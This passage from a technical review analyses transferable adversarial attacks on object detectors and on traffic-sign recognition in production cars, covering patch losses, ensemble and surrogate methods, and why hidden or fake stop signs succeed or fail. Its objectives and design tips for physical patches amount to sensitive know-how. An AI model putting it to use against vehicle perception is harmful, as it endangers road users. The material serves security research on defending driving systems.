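Newer attacks have no consistent advantage here. VNI-FGSM and Admix, both from 2021, each beat the more recent OPS in both equal-surrogate columns, and even AutoAttack beats it on CIFAR-10. But OPS was the strongest of the seven attacks that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the ranking depends on the models and the budget.

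### T-SEA's three self-ensemble devices

T-SEA applies the idea of averaging to patches. In Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, a different team from the one behind AdvSerial, the starting point is an analogy with ordinary training. A network can overfit its training images, and a patch can overfit the images and the detector used to make it. The paper cites a standard result that the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to

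√(log c / N)

where N is the amount of training data and c measures the complexity of what is being trained. An attacker can therefore try to increase N, by using more images and more detectors, or to reduce c. T-SEA does both with only one detector.

It varies the training photographs by cropping, resizing and rotating them and changing their brightness and colour, but keeps these changes small so that the photographs still look natural.

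To get more varied detectors, it randomly changes the surrogate. Many networks contain residual blocks, which take an input z and add a correction F(z) to it. T-SEA replaces the usual output, z + F(z), with

z + (β + α − αβ) · F(z)

Here β is randomly 0 or 1, and α is a random number close to 1. If β is 1, the factor in brackets is 1 and the block works normally. If β is 0, the factor is α, so the correction becomes slightly stronger or weaker. The patch is therefore optimised against a slightly different detector each time.

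The third technique, patch cutout, reduces complexity. During training, T-SEA sometimes covers a random square of the patch with a single value, so the patch can't depend on one small area.

The analogy is imperfect because the formula assumes that the training examples are independent, while all the altered detectors share the same underlying weights. In the averaging calculation, these detectors probably reduce n much more than c.

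Patches made on YOLOv2 with AdvPatch, the older method, lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of seven other detectors to an average of 36.5, while T-SEA patches lowered it to 9.2. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the averages were 57.2 for AdvPatch and 40.3 for T-SEA. Some of the gain may come from two other changes to AdvPatch. T-SEA lowers the learning rate more gradually, and it trains with a smaller patch, which encourages large-scale patterns that survive resizing.

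### P3A's loss

T-SEA minimises the surrogate's objectness scores. In P3A, Cao and colleagues kept the three self-ensemble devices but changed the loss for each image to

L = max_j [o_j · s_j · IoU(b_j, b_max)]

For candidate box j, o_j is the objectness score, s_j is the score for "person", and b_j is the box itself. b_max is the box around the largest person in the image. The maximum is taken over the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness and class score.

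Suppose one candidate box has an objectness of 0.9, a class score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9 with the largest pedestrian, while a second has 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3. A loss that multiplies only objectness and class score would target the second box, whose product is 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the first. P3A also multiplies by IoU, which gives 0.73 for the first box and 0.27 for the second, so it targets the box that best locates the pedestrian.

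Cao and colleagues designed this loss to raise the practical attack success rate (PASR), but the two don't quite match. The attacker can lower the loss by moving a box as well as by lowering its scores. If the first box kept its scores but its IoU fell to 0.2, its product would drop from 0.73 to 0.16, and the loss would fall to 0.27, the product for the second box. The detector would still report a box touching the pedestrian, so the attack would count as a failure under PASR. In practice, moving boxes seems hard. When the team minimised IoU alone, it fell only to about 0.6, and the attack failed even on a single image.

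P3A achieved a higher PASR than T-SEA in 54 of the 56 transfers between different detectors in the main comparison. The average gain was 7.5 points, part of which came from the padding for distant pedestrians.

An ablation on YOLOv3 compared four losses: IoU alone, IoU with the class score, IoU with objectness, and all three multiplied together. The full product worked best, and IoU alone gave no benefit. The ablation did not test the class score multiplied by objectness without IoU, which would show how much IoU adds.

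### Comparing fourteen patches

Cao's team also tested P3A and 13 earlier patches on the same eight detectors. Twelve of the 14 patches were optimised on YOLOv2 and two, CAP and FDA, on YOLOv5. T-SEA beat the other 12 earlier patches on every detector by mAP, although several were newer, but only on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny by PASR. P3A had the highest PASR on every detector except YOLOv5, where CAP had white-box access.

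P3A also did best in the team's outdoor test, which used YOLOv4-tiny and covered only one pedestrian on one road. It hid the pedestrian for up to 2.3 seconds at a time, compared with 0.4 seconds for AdvPatch, 0.3 for T-SEA and 0.17 for NAP, a patch designed to look natural.

The digital comparison tested the patches on the same images, but the patches had been trained under different conditions. Where possible, the team used other researchers' published patches, and some of those researchers had prioritised appearance over transfer.

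A new method's lead over AdvPatch may depend on which version of AdvPatch the researchers used. In Cao's test, AdvPatch hardly beat random noise on YOLOv2, with an mAP of 76 compared with 82 for noise. In the T-SEA paper, an AdvPatch patch made on YOLOv2 lowered that detector's mAP to 5.7. The two tests used different images, but such a large gap suggests that the patches also differed.

### AdvAD and ensembles of detectors

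An ensemble attack optimises one patch p on several surrogates by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

Σ α_m · L_m(p), summed over the surrogates m

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogate models for its attack, AdvAD. It tests the attack on those two detectors and SSD, so SSD is the only unseen one. The table gives mAP on COCO, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

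| Patch | Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| White | None | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

Against SSD, AdvAD lowers mAP by 20.0 points more than a white patch does, while AdvPatch, with one surrogate, lowers it by 14.6 points more. On Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, AdvAD's lead over AdvPatch on SSD is only 2.5 points. The comparison on Faster R-CNN favours AdvAD because AdvAD, unlike AdvPatch and T-SEA, used that detector in training, which also affects the averages over the three detectors.

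Zhu and colleagues also tried other ensembles, so their results can be used for a leave-one-out test, in which each detector in turn is left out of the ensemble. All results are mAP on COCO.

| Unseen detector | Surrogates | White patch | Ensemble without this detector | Ensemble of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 52.1 | 32.1 | 30.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5, SSD | 45.6 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
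| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 53.8 | 28.2 | 22.9 |

The patches transferred to all three unseen detectors. SSD was a favourable choice for the main test because leaving it out of the ensemble weakened the attack by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for Faster R-CNN and 5.3 for YOLOv5.

The Faster R-CNN results also weaken the case for ensembles. The AdvAD patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 33.9, but AdvPatch lowered it to 33.6 using YOLOv5 alone. AdvAD therefore outperforms AdvPatch on unseen SSD but not on unseen Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues did not test AdvAD with a single surrogate, so the gain on SSD could also come from its loss or its training images.

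### Does dynamic weighting help?

AdvAD adjusts the weights α_m during training:

α_m ← α_m − η · ∂L_total/∂α_m

If the total loss is the weighted sum above, its derivative with respect to α_m is L_m, so the rule subtracts η · L_m from each weight and then rescales the weights. Suppose two surrogates start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight of the surrogate with the larger loss to stop one model from dominating. However, a large loss can also mean that the detector still finds the object, so the rule may give less weight to the detector that the attack fools least.

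Dynamic weighting made little difference. Without it, mAP was 0.3 points higher on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be chance.

By contrast, *Ensemble-Based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) found that normalising the models' weights was critical to ensemble attacks on detectors. The two results are compatible. A detector whose loss is naturally much larger than the others' will dominate an unweighted sum, but AdvAD's losses may already have been similar in size, leaving the weighting little to correct.

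The other ablations matter more for SSD, the only unseen detector. Removing patch cutout weakened the attack, raising SSD's mAP by 1.0 point, which supports T-SEA's claim that cutout reduces overfitting. Removing the classification loss strengthened the attack on SSD, lowering its mAP from 32.1 to 30.3, but raised Faster R-CNN's from 29.3 to 34.2. The classification loss therefore helped against Faster R-CNN, a surrogate, but hurt transfer to SSD. This result also counts against the idea that attacking class scores should help against SSD because SSD has no separate objectness score, although a single ablation can't settle that.

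The paper describes AdvAD as combining feature-level and output-level gradients. Its published loss, however, contains only objectness, classification and total-variation terms.

### Training a better surrogate

Instead of adding surrogates, an attacker can train one surrogate differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for training methods that would make the loss smoother without reducing gradient similarity. One was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its parameters change slightly:

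minimise, over θ, the maximum of L(θ′) over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

Another, Jacobian regularisation, adds a penalty λ · ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖ to the training loss, so that small changes to the image have less effect on the network's outputs. The table gives the success rates of plain projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 8, averaged over four target networks for each dataset.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 images | ImageNette images |
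|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 27% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 58% |
| SAM | 97% | 52% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94% | 70% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 98% | 77% |

SAM also improved gradient alignment. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG16 rose from 0.14 to 0.20 with SAM and to 0.22 with both methods. Across all surrogates in the study, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the target and the budget.

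These gains were larger than those from better optimisation. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4, plain PGD succeeded 81% of the time when it used the surrogate trained with both methods. With an ordinary surrogate, PGD with momentum succeeded 60% of the time, and it stayed below 81% even when random transformations were added.

A single good surrogate could also beat an ensemble of ordinary ones. Zhang's team tested LGV, which keeps training a network at a high learning rate and saves versions of it along the way to form an ensemble. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121, the success rate was 36% with one ordinary surrogate, 53% with an LGV ensemble of ordinary surrogates, and 65% with the single surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. Applying ordinary LGV to that last surrogate lowered the success rate.

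None of this work used detectors. Surrogate choice clearly matters for patches, since SSD was the best surrogate in Cao's matrix. However, researchers have not yet tested whether SAM or Jacobian regularisation would make a detector a better surrogate.

### Are robust models better surrogates?

Differences in targets and budgets explain much of the apparent disagreement among three studies of surrogates trained on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues found that slight robustness helps transfer and strong robustness hurts it. Fenaux and colleagues reported in November 2025 that a defended surrogate's robustness made no clear difference. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) concluded that robust models produce more transferable attacks.

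Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples and chose four small ones as surrogates, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to attack eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The table compares the targets' loss of accuracy with the increase in error that Fenaux and colleagues measured on ImageNet. All values are percentage points, averaged over the targets. The robust surrogate shown for Fenaux and colleagues is their medium-robustness one.

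| Surrogate | Awad, ordinary targets | Awad, robust targets | Fenaux, ordinary targets | Fenaux, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.4 | 16.2 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust | 51.7 | 51.2 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Both studies find that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, and Zhang and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Their attacks on a VGG16 with strong adversarial training succeeded 22% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 70% of the time with a surrogate trained in the same way as the target. Better gradient alignment may explain this. When the target had slight adversarial training, adversarially training the surrogate raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' gradients from 0.13 to 0.18.

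On ordinary targets, robust surrogates have a small advantage in Awad's results and a large disadvantage in Fenaux's. Different budgets probably explain much of this disagreement. Awad's team trained its robust models with a budget of 2 levels and attacked with a budget of 16. Fenaux's team took its defended models from RobustBench, a public collection whose ImageNet models are tested at a budget of 4, and attacked with that same budget. If a model resists changes of that size, an attacker can find few that fool it.

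Awad's models were therefore only slightly robust, so their success as surrogates fits Zhang's finding. A larger perturbation budget may also let a strongly robust surrogate work well. At a budget of 16, adversarial examples made on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images.

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on visible parts of objects. For a picture of an ostrich, their robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. This shared reliance is a plausible explanation for transfer between robust models, but the evidence for it is a few example pictures.

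Architecture also mattered in the experiment. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate against ordinary targets than the robust versions of the three other architectures. When the surrogate and target came from the same family, an ordinary surrogate could also be better than a robust one. Examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8%, compared with 12% for examples from a robust DenseNet-121.

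Fenaux and colleagues found no clear correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer, but their experiment was limited to defended CIFAR-10 models. They ranked the 68 models by resistance to white-box attack, divided them into ten groups and picked one surrogate at random from each. They then used the ten surrogates to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

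With only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A linear correlation can also miss a pattern like the one Zhang and colleagues found, in which transfer rises with robustness and then falls. And because every surrogate and target was defended, the test can't show whether a slightly robust surrogate works better than a non-robust one against an undefended target.

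### Does it help to hide a defence?

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, a defender might benefit from keeping its defence status secret. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose a defended or an undefended model. The table gives the target's error rate for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

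| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces that the target is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the target's error rate is 36.4%. If the defender keeps the choice secret, the defender's best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.1% whether the attacker's surrogate is defended or undefended, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points.

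Secrecy helped only slightly, by at most 1.04 points, and in only 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

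## Do attacks made on research models fool sign recognition in production cars?

Attacks made on research models mostly failed to fool production cars in the first large test. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four production cars past traffic signs altered to fool research models. The attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, research model, sign and car, and succeeded in every run for the other two. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

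The two averages measure different things. The older papers counted video frames, while Wang's team counted whole drives past a sign, and a car can recover from many bad frames.

### Between the image file and the dashboard

An attacker optimises a pattern as exact pixel values, but several things change those values or weaken their effect before a car displays the sign it has recognised.

| Stage | Effect on the attack | Can the attacker simulate it? |
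|---|---|---|
| Printing | Shifts colours, and can't reproduce some of them | Partly, by penalising colours that print badly |
| Distance and angle | Shrink and skew the pattern | Yes, by resizing and tilting the image |
| Light | Adds shadow, glare or reflections | Partly |
| Camera and image processing | Add blur and noise, and adjust brightness and colour | Partly, since the car's settings are unknown |
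| The car's detector | Has an unknown design and unknown training data | Only through a surrogate |
| Tracking and memory | Combine many frames into one decision | Not by optimising single images |

In 2017, researchers doubted that a printed pattern could fool a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested stop signs that another team had made to fool a classifier, and found that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected the signs. The paper argued that detectors are probably harder to fool than classifiers because they can't place their boxes very accurately, and that a successful pattern would have to work despite simultaneous changes in scale, viewing angle, box position and light.

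### Optimising over random views

Attackers now try to meet this requirement by optimising a pattern over many simulated views of the sign, a method called expectation over transformation. RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) began as an attack on classifiers, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* adapted it to detectors with this objective:

minimise λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E_i[J(x_i + T_i(M·δ))] over δ

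The mask M confines the pattern δ to the sign. TV is the total-variation penalty, and λ sets its weight. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Each x_i shows the sign in a different view, and T_i moves and rotates the pattern to match. J is the highest stop-sign probability in any candidate box, and E_i averages it over the views.

The random-resizing methods that improve transfer between models use the same kind of average, but their random changes stand in for other models instead of other views of the sign. The simulated views must be varied enough for the attack to work. RP2's first patterns for detectors failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers added random positions and rotations.

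Zhao and colleagues found that random distortions were still not enough, because detectors also use a sign's surroundings. Their attack, which later work calls SIB after the paper's title, hid a stop sign more easily indoors than outdoors, and more easily without its pole. The table gives the share of video frames in which the pattern hid the sign from the model used to make it.

| | YOLOv3, indoors | YOLOv3, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
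|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign without a pole | 100% | 76.6% | 91.1% | 81% |
| Sign on a pole | 92.4% | 53% | 75.1% | 67% |

Cars normally encounter signs on poles outdoors, which is the hardest case for an attack. Zhao's team therefore optimised the pattern on pictures of a complete sign against plausible street backgrounds. Compared with random backgrounds, this raised the attack's success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. They also kept the colours pale, because printers reproduce pale colours more accurately.

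The third attack, FTE, comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia et al., 2022). It adds random blur to imitate a shaking camera and random changes of resolution to imitate distance.

The attacker still doesn't know how the car's own detector works. The method also scores a pattern by its average success over the simulated views, so a pattern can score well even if it always fails at one of the distances an approaching car passes through.

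### What the original papers measured

All three papers reported that their hiding attacks transferred to other detectors in physical tests. For the two papers with detailed figures, the table shows the share of video frames in which the target detector missed the stop sign outdoors.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Transfer outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, stickers | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% |
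| SIB | YOLOv3 | Four other detectors | 21% on average (9% to 46%) |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | Four other detectors | 71% on average (58% to 78%) |

The RP2 figure of 18.9% comes from 47 of 249 frames in one set of outdoor recordings. Indoors, the same stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 58.9% of frames. The test discarded detections below 80% confidence, which makes a sign easier to hide, so 18.9% is a fairly generous estimate of the attack's success.

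SIB's eight outdoor results average 46.1%, but patterns made on the Faster R-CNN surrogate transferred more than three times as well as those made on YOLOv3. If the 51.6% is a plain average of the three papers' figures, FTE's figure must be about 90%.

Some of these papers also report driving tests, but these tested research models on recorded video, not the car's own sign recognition. Zhao's team mounted a phone inside a car, recorded a stop sign while driving, and ran YOLOv3 on the video. Their pattern hid the sign in 75% of frames on a straight road at 6 km/h and in 72% at 30 km/h. In a similar test, FTE hid a speed-limit sign from YOLOv5 in 96% of 824 frames.

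Jia and colleagues tested one production car, an unnamed 2021 model that recognised only speed-limit signs. It displayed a limit only after passing the sign. It did not display 40 after passing an altered 40 sign, so the researchers counted the attack as a success. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, also reported fooling a production system. Results from single cars do not show whether the attacks work on cars in general.

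### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang's team chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the three hiding attacks that had shown physical transfer, and so were the most likely to work on a car. They reproduced each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of six versions. The attacks targeted stop signs and American 25 mph speed-limit signs.

The four cars came from leading brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers named five models without saying which four they had tested. They reported their findings to the companies.

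In each run, a car drove towards the altered sign at 5 mph. The attack counted as a failure if the car's display showed the sign correctly. The team repeated every combination three times.

With six versions of the attacks, 30 combinations correspond to five pairs of car and sign. So only one of the four cars can have faced both signs, assuming that the team tried all six versions on every pair. Both successful combinations involved the same car and its stop-sign function. This changes what the average of 6.67% means:

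- Against that car's stop-sign function, two of the six versions worked, or 33%.
- Against the other four functions, none of 24 combinations worked.
- At least one version fooled one of the five functions, or 20%.

The average applies to an attacker who picks an attack and a car at random. An attacker who could first test the attacks on the same model of car would do much better against the vulnerable function, because the two attacks that worked on it succeeded in all three runs. Trying all six versions would not have helped against the other functions.

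Wang's team concludes that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than research models. This is true of one stop-sign function, but the evidence comes from two combinations with three runs each. The team also concludes that FTE's earlier success on a production car does not generalise.

### How far the results reach

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three equally often. The 30 combinations taken together are more informative. None had a mixed result, which would be very unlikely if many of them had intermediate success rates. Whether an attack worked seems to have depended much more on the pattern, the car and the sign than on chance.

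The researchers checked their own reproductions of the attacks before using them on the cars, but a reproduction can still be weaker than the original. Only two of the six versions, SIB on Faster R-CNN and FTE on YOLOv5, use a surrogate from the original paper. The RP2 detector attack originally used YOLOv2, and SIB used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The 25 mph signs were also a new kind of target for RP2 and SIB, whose published detector results concern stop signs.

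Because the cars are anonymous, other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same cars. Readers also cannot tell whether two of the cars used sign recognition from the same supplier, which would make the sample less varied than it looks. A car's software can also change after the test.

In addition, the display shows whether the car recognised a sign, but not how it would have braked or accelerated.

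### Spatial memorisation

Wang and his colleagues found that many of the cars keep a sign's type and location in memory until they have finished responding to it, which normally means until they have passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. To test for it, they showed a stop sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds.

This design makes sense even without attackers, because a lorry may block the driver's view of a stop sign for a few seconds, but the car still has to stop there.

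Storing detected signs in memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack fails if the car detects the sign even once during the approach, because the car then keeps the sign in memory, whereas an appearing attack needs only one false detection to succeed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a car's approach split into two equal stretches. An attack fails in every frame of one stretch and succeeds in every frame of the other, so its frame-level success rate is 50%. At the system level, a hiding attack with this record succeeds 0% of the time and an appearing attack 100%.

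*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* assumed that a real system would generally base its decisions on a majority of predictions rather than a few frames. Under that rule, RP2's stickers would have defeated YOLOv2 outdoors, where they hid the sign in 63.5% of frames. With spatial memorisation, the car has many chances to detect and remember the sign in the remaining 36.5%.

### From frames to system-level success

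To turn these rules into a measure, Wang's team divides the approach into segments of length v · t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the system can memorise a sign. Each segment is one opportunity to memorise it. Over a distance d, the number of opportunities is about

m = d / (v · t)

Let p_i be the probability that a hiding attack works throughout opportunity i, and q_i the probability that an appearing attack works during it. If the opportunities are independent, then

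hiding succeeds with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − q_m)

A hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working at each of ten opportunities succeeds overall only 35% of the time, because it must work at all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An appearing attack with just a 10% chance at each opportunity succeeds overall 65% of the time, because it needs to work only once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The hiding attack therefore scores far higher on the usual measure, the success rate per opportunity, even though it succeeds much less often overall.

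When the team applied its system-level measure to existing attacks on research models, the average success rate of white-box attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks transferred to other research models had a system-level success rate of about 13%. White-box attackers know the model completely, so their attacks lose nothing in transfer. Even so, attacks that fool a model in more than half of all frames may rarely hide a sign for an entire approach.

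The measure also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Wang's team found that some attack designs raised success by more than 20 percentage points when measured per frame but by only about 1 point at system level. The formula shows how this can happen. Zhao's realistic backgrounds raised SIB's success on YOLOv3 from 31% to 53%. If these were the probabilities of success at each of ten independent opportunities, system-level success would rise from almost zero to 0.2%. An attacker therefore gains much more from making a very good hiding attack nearly perfect than from making a mediocre one somewhat better.

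The ranking of hiding and appearing attacks can also reverse. On a straight road at 6 km/h, SIB's hiding attack worked in 75% of frames and its appearing attack in 63%. If a hiding attack must work at every opportunity and an appearing attack only once, then over ten independent opportunities with those probabilities, the hiding attack would succeed 6% of the time and the appearing attack almost always.

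### Where independence fails

Successive views of a sign are correlated because they share the same printed pattern, weather, camera and detector, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. With ten perfectly correlated opportunities, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of success at each would succeed overall 90% of the time, compared with 35% if the opportunities were independent. An appearing attack with a 10% chance at each would succeed 10% of the time instead of 65%. Correlation therefore raises the success rate of hiding attacks and lowers that of appearing attacks, so the product formula probably exaggerates the difference between them.

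The success rate also changes with distance, so the average over an approach can be misleading. Suppose a hiding attack has a 99% chance of success on nine opportunities and a 9% chance on a tenth. The average is 90%, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding the sign all ten times is 8%. In Zhao's tests, hiding worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector sees a nearby sign more clearly. Every car that passes a sign goes through this closer range, where the attack is weaker. Appearing attacks, by contrast, worked best close up.

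Hiding attacks are less likely to succeed at low speed, because a slower car has more opportunities to memorise the sign. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and memorising it takes one second, a car has about 13 opportunities at 5 mph and two at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each opportunity would hide it at all of them 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time at 30 mph. The slow speed in the car test may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road. The share of frames in which Zhao's attack succeeded hardly changed between 6 and 30 km/h, which suggests that motion blur would not cancel this effect. The bias is smaller for stop signs, because drivers slow down for them.

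### How much does memory explain?

Spatial memorisation can't explain the whole gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. One of the four cars showed no evidence of memorising signs, yet every attack on it failed. Both successful combinations were against a car that memorises signs. Those two patterns presumably hid the stop sign whenever the car could have memorised it, so memorisation does not protect a car if the detector never registers the sign.

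The failure on the car without memory may have occurred because its detector differs from the surrogates in design or training data, or because its camera blurs away the details on which the patterns depend. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since it is almost as strict on the attacker as memory is. An attack failed if the car displayed the sign correctly, so a brief detection may have been enough to defeat it, even on a car that forgets signs quickly.

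On public roads, hiding a speed-limit sign may also make no difference if the car already has the limit from its map. Zimmer and colleagues note that some cars use map data alongside the camera, although this data may be missing or out of date on new roads and at construction sites.

The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from poor transfer to the cars' detectors and how much from memory and scoring. To separate them, researchers would need the detector's output for each frame, which the display doesn't show. A manufacturer with access to that output could measure p_i at every distance and compare the product of these values with the result of the whole drive.

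### Later tests with vehicles

If memory works as Wang's team describes, appearing attacks should do better on production cars than hiding attacks. DiffSign, a later appearing attack from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, fits this prediction, succeeding in 97% of runs on cars from two brands. But DiffSign's patterns also differ from those of RP2, SIB and FTE, and the cars may differ too, so memory may not explain its higher success rate.

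Zimmer and colleagues tested their projected infrared patterns from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h and report success rates of up to 100% across their physical experiments. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter, and the researchers argue that many car cameras lack one because filters add cost and reduce visibility in low light. The attack's success can therefore depend as much on the camera's hardware as on the network, and nobody can tell from a surrogate trained on ordinary photographs whether a particular car has the filter.

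## Do sign-like patterns and readable text transfer better than pixel noise?

An attacker can fit a pattern to the small sensitivities of one network, or build it from features that any competent network has to use. A detector can hardly find stop signs without responding to red octagons, so a decoy that looks somewhat like a stop sign should fool many detectors, including ones the attacker has never seen. Words on a sign should similarly fool many driving models that can read. The evidence supports this fairly well for fake traffic signs, but much less clearly for text.

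### Fake stop signs from a written description

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, made fake stop signs without optimising them against any detector. They prompted diffusion models, which generate images from written descriptions, for stop signs with the wrong shape, colour, text or surface pattern, and called this the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack.

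Five detectors, including YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR, still detected a stop sign in most of the images. When the description changed all four features at once, the average detection rate fell to 6%, 28% or 32%, depending on the diffusion model. YOLOv5 was the hardest to fool, and detected a stop sign in at most 6% of these images from any of the three diffusion models.

The researchers also printed 11 images and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for eight of them. They chose the images by detector confidence, especially YOLOv5's, so the 73% success rate applies to a favourable selection. The prints also worked less reliably when the distance changed. The later attack *MAGIC* (2024) was a response to practical obstacles to using NDD outside the laboratory.

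Sato and colleagues suspect that diffusion models add non-robust features to their images. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures processed to remove such features. Both recognised 93% of the generated stop signs that kept all their visible features. When all four visible features were removed, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the other classifier labelled 61%. Non-robust features may account for some of the effect, but they leave much of it unexplained, since the second classifier's rate was still 61%. Some visible likeness to a stop sign may have survived, and the classifiers had to assign one of COCO's classes even if none fitted well.

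### Optimising the decoy

DiffSign, the attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025), generates an image with a diffusion model and adjusts it until a surrogate detector, YOLOv5, reports the target sign. The objective also keeps the image close to a description of something else, such as a ghost, so that the generator doesn't just draw the real sign.

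The DiffSign paper compares its attack with NDD and with SIB, the pixel-based attack by Zhao and colleagues. The fake stop signs were pasted onto ordinary photographs at random sizes and angles, for 1,000 trials. The table gives the share of trials in which each detector reported a stop sign.

| Target | NDD without the word STOP | NDD with the word STOP | SIB | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.8% | 31.0% | 98.6% (surrogate) | 92.8% |
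| YOLOv4 | 1.6% | 28.2% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.3% | 39.9% | 0.5% | 82.2% (surrogate) |
| YOLO11 | 11.9% | 44.4% | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.5% | 71.7% | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 44.4% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 11.9% | 45.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| SSD | 6.0% | 28.1% | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Average | 15.3% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 82.7% |

SIB's average of 17.0% includes its own surrogate and falls to 5.4% without it. DiffSign's average barely changes when its surrogate is excluded, from 82.7% to 82.8%. DiffSign works better on four unseen detectors than on its surrogate, so it shows little sign of overfitting.

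This is strong evidence against SIB, but weaker evidence against pixel patterns in general. SIB dates from 2018. The comparison also used patterns made on YOLOv3, which was a much worse surrogate than Faster R-CNN in Zhao's outdoor tests of hiding attacks. A newer pixel attack with a better surrogate might have narrowed the gap.

NDD did much worse here than in Sato's original study, where the detectors found 88% of the stop signs that one diffusion model generated with altered text. DiffSign shrank the fake signs to between 60 and 150 pixels across and placed them in busy scenes, whereas the original study tested the generated images themselves. The two studies also used different diffusion models and prompts.

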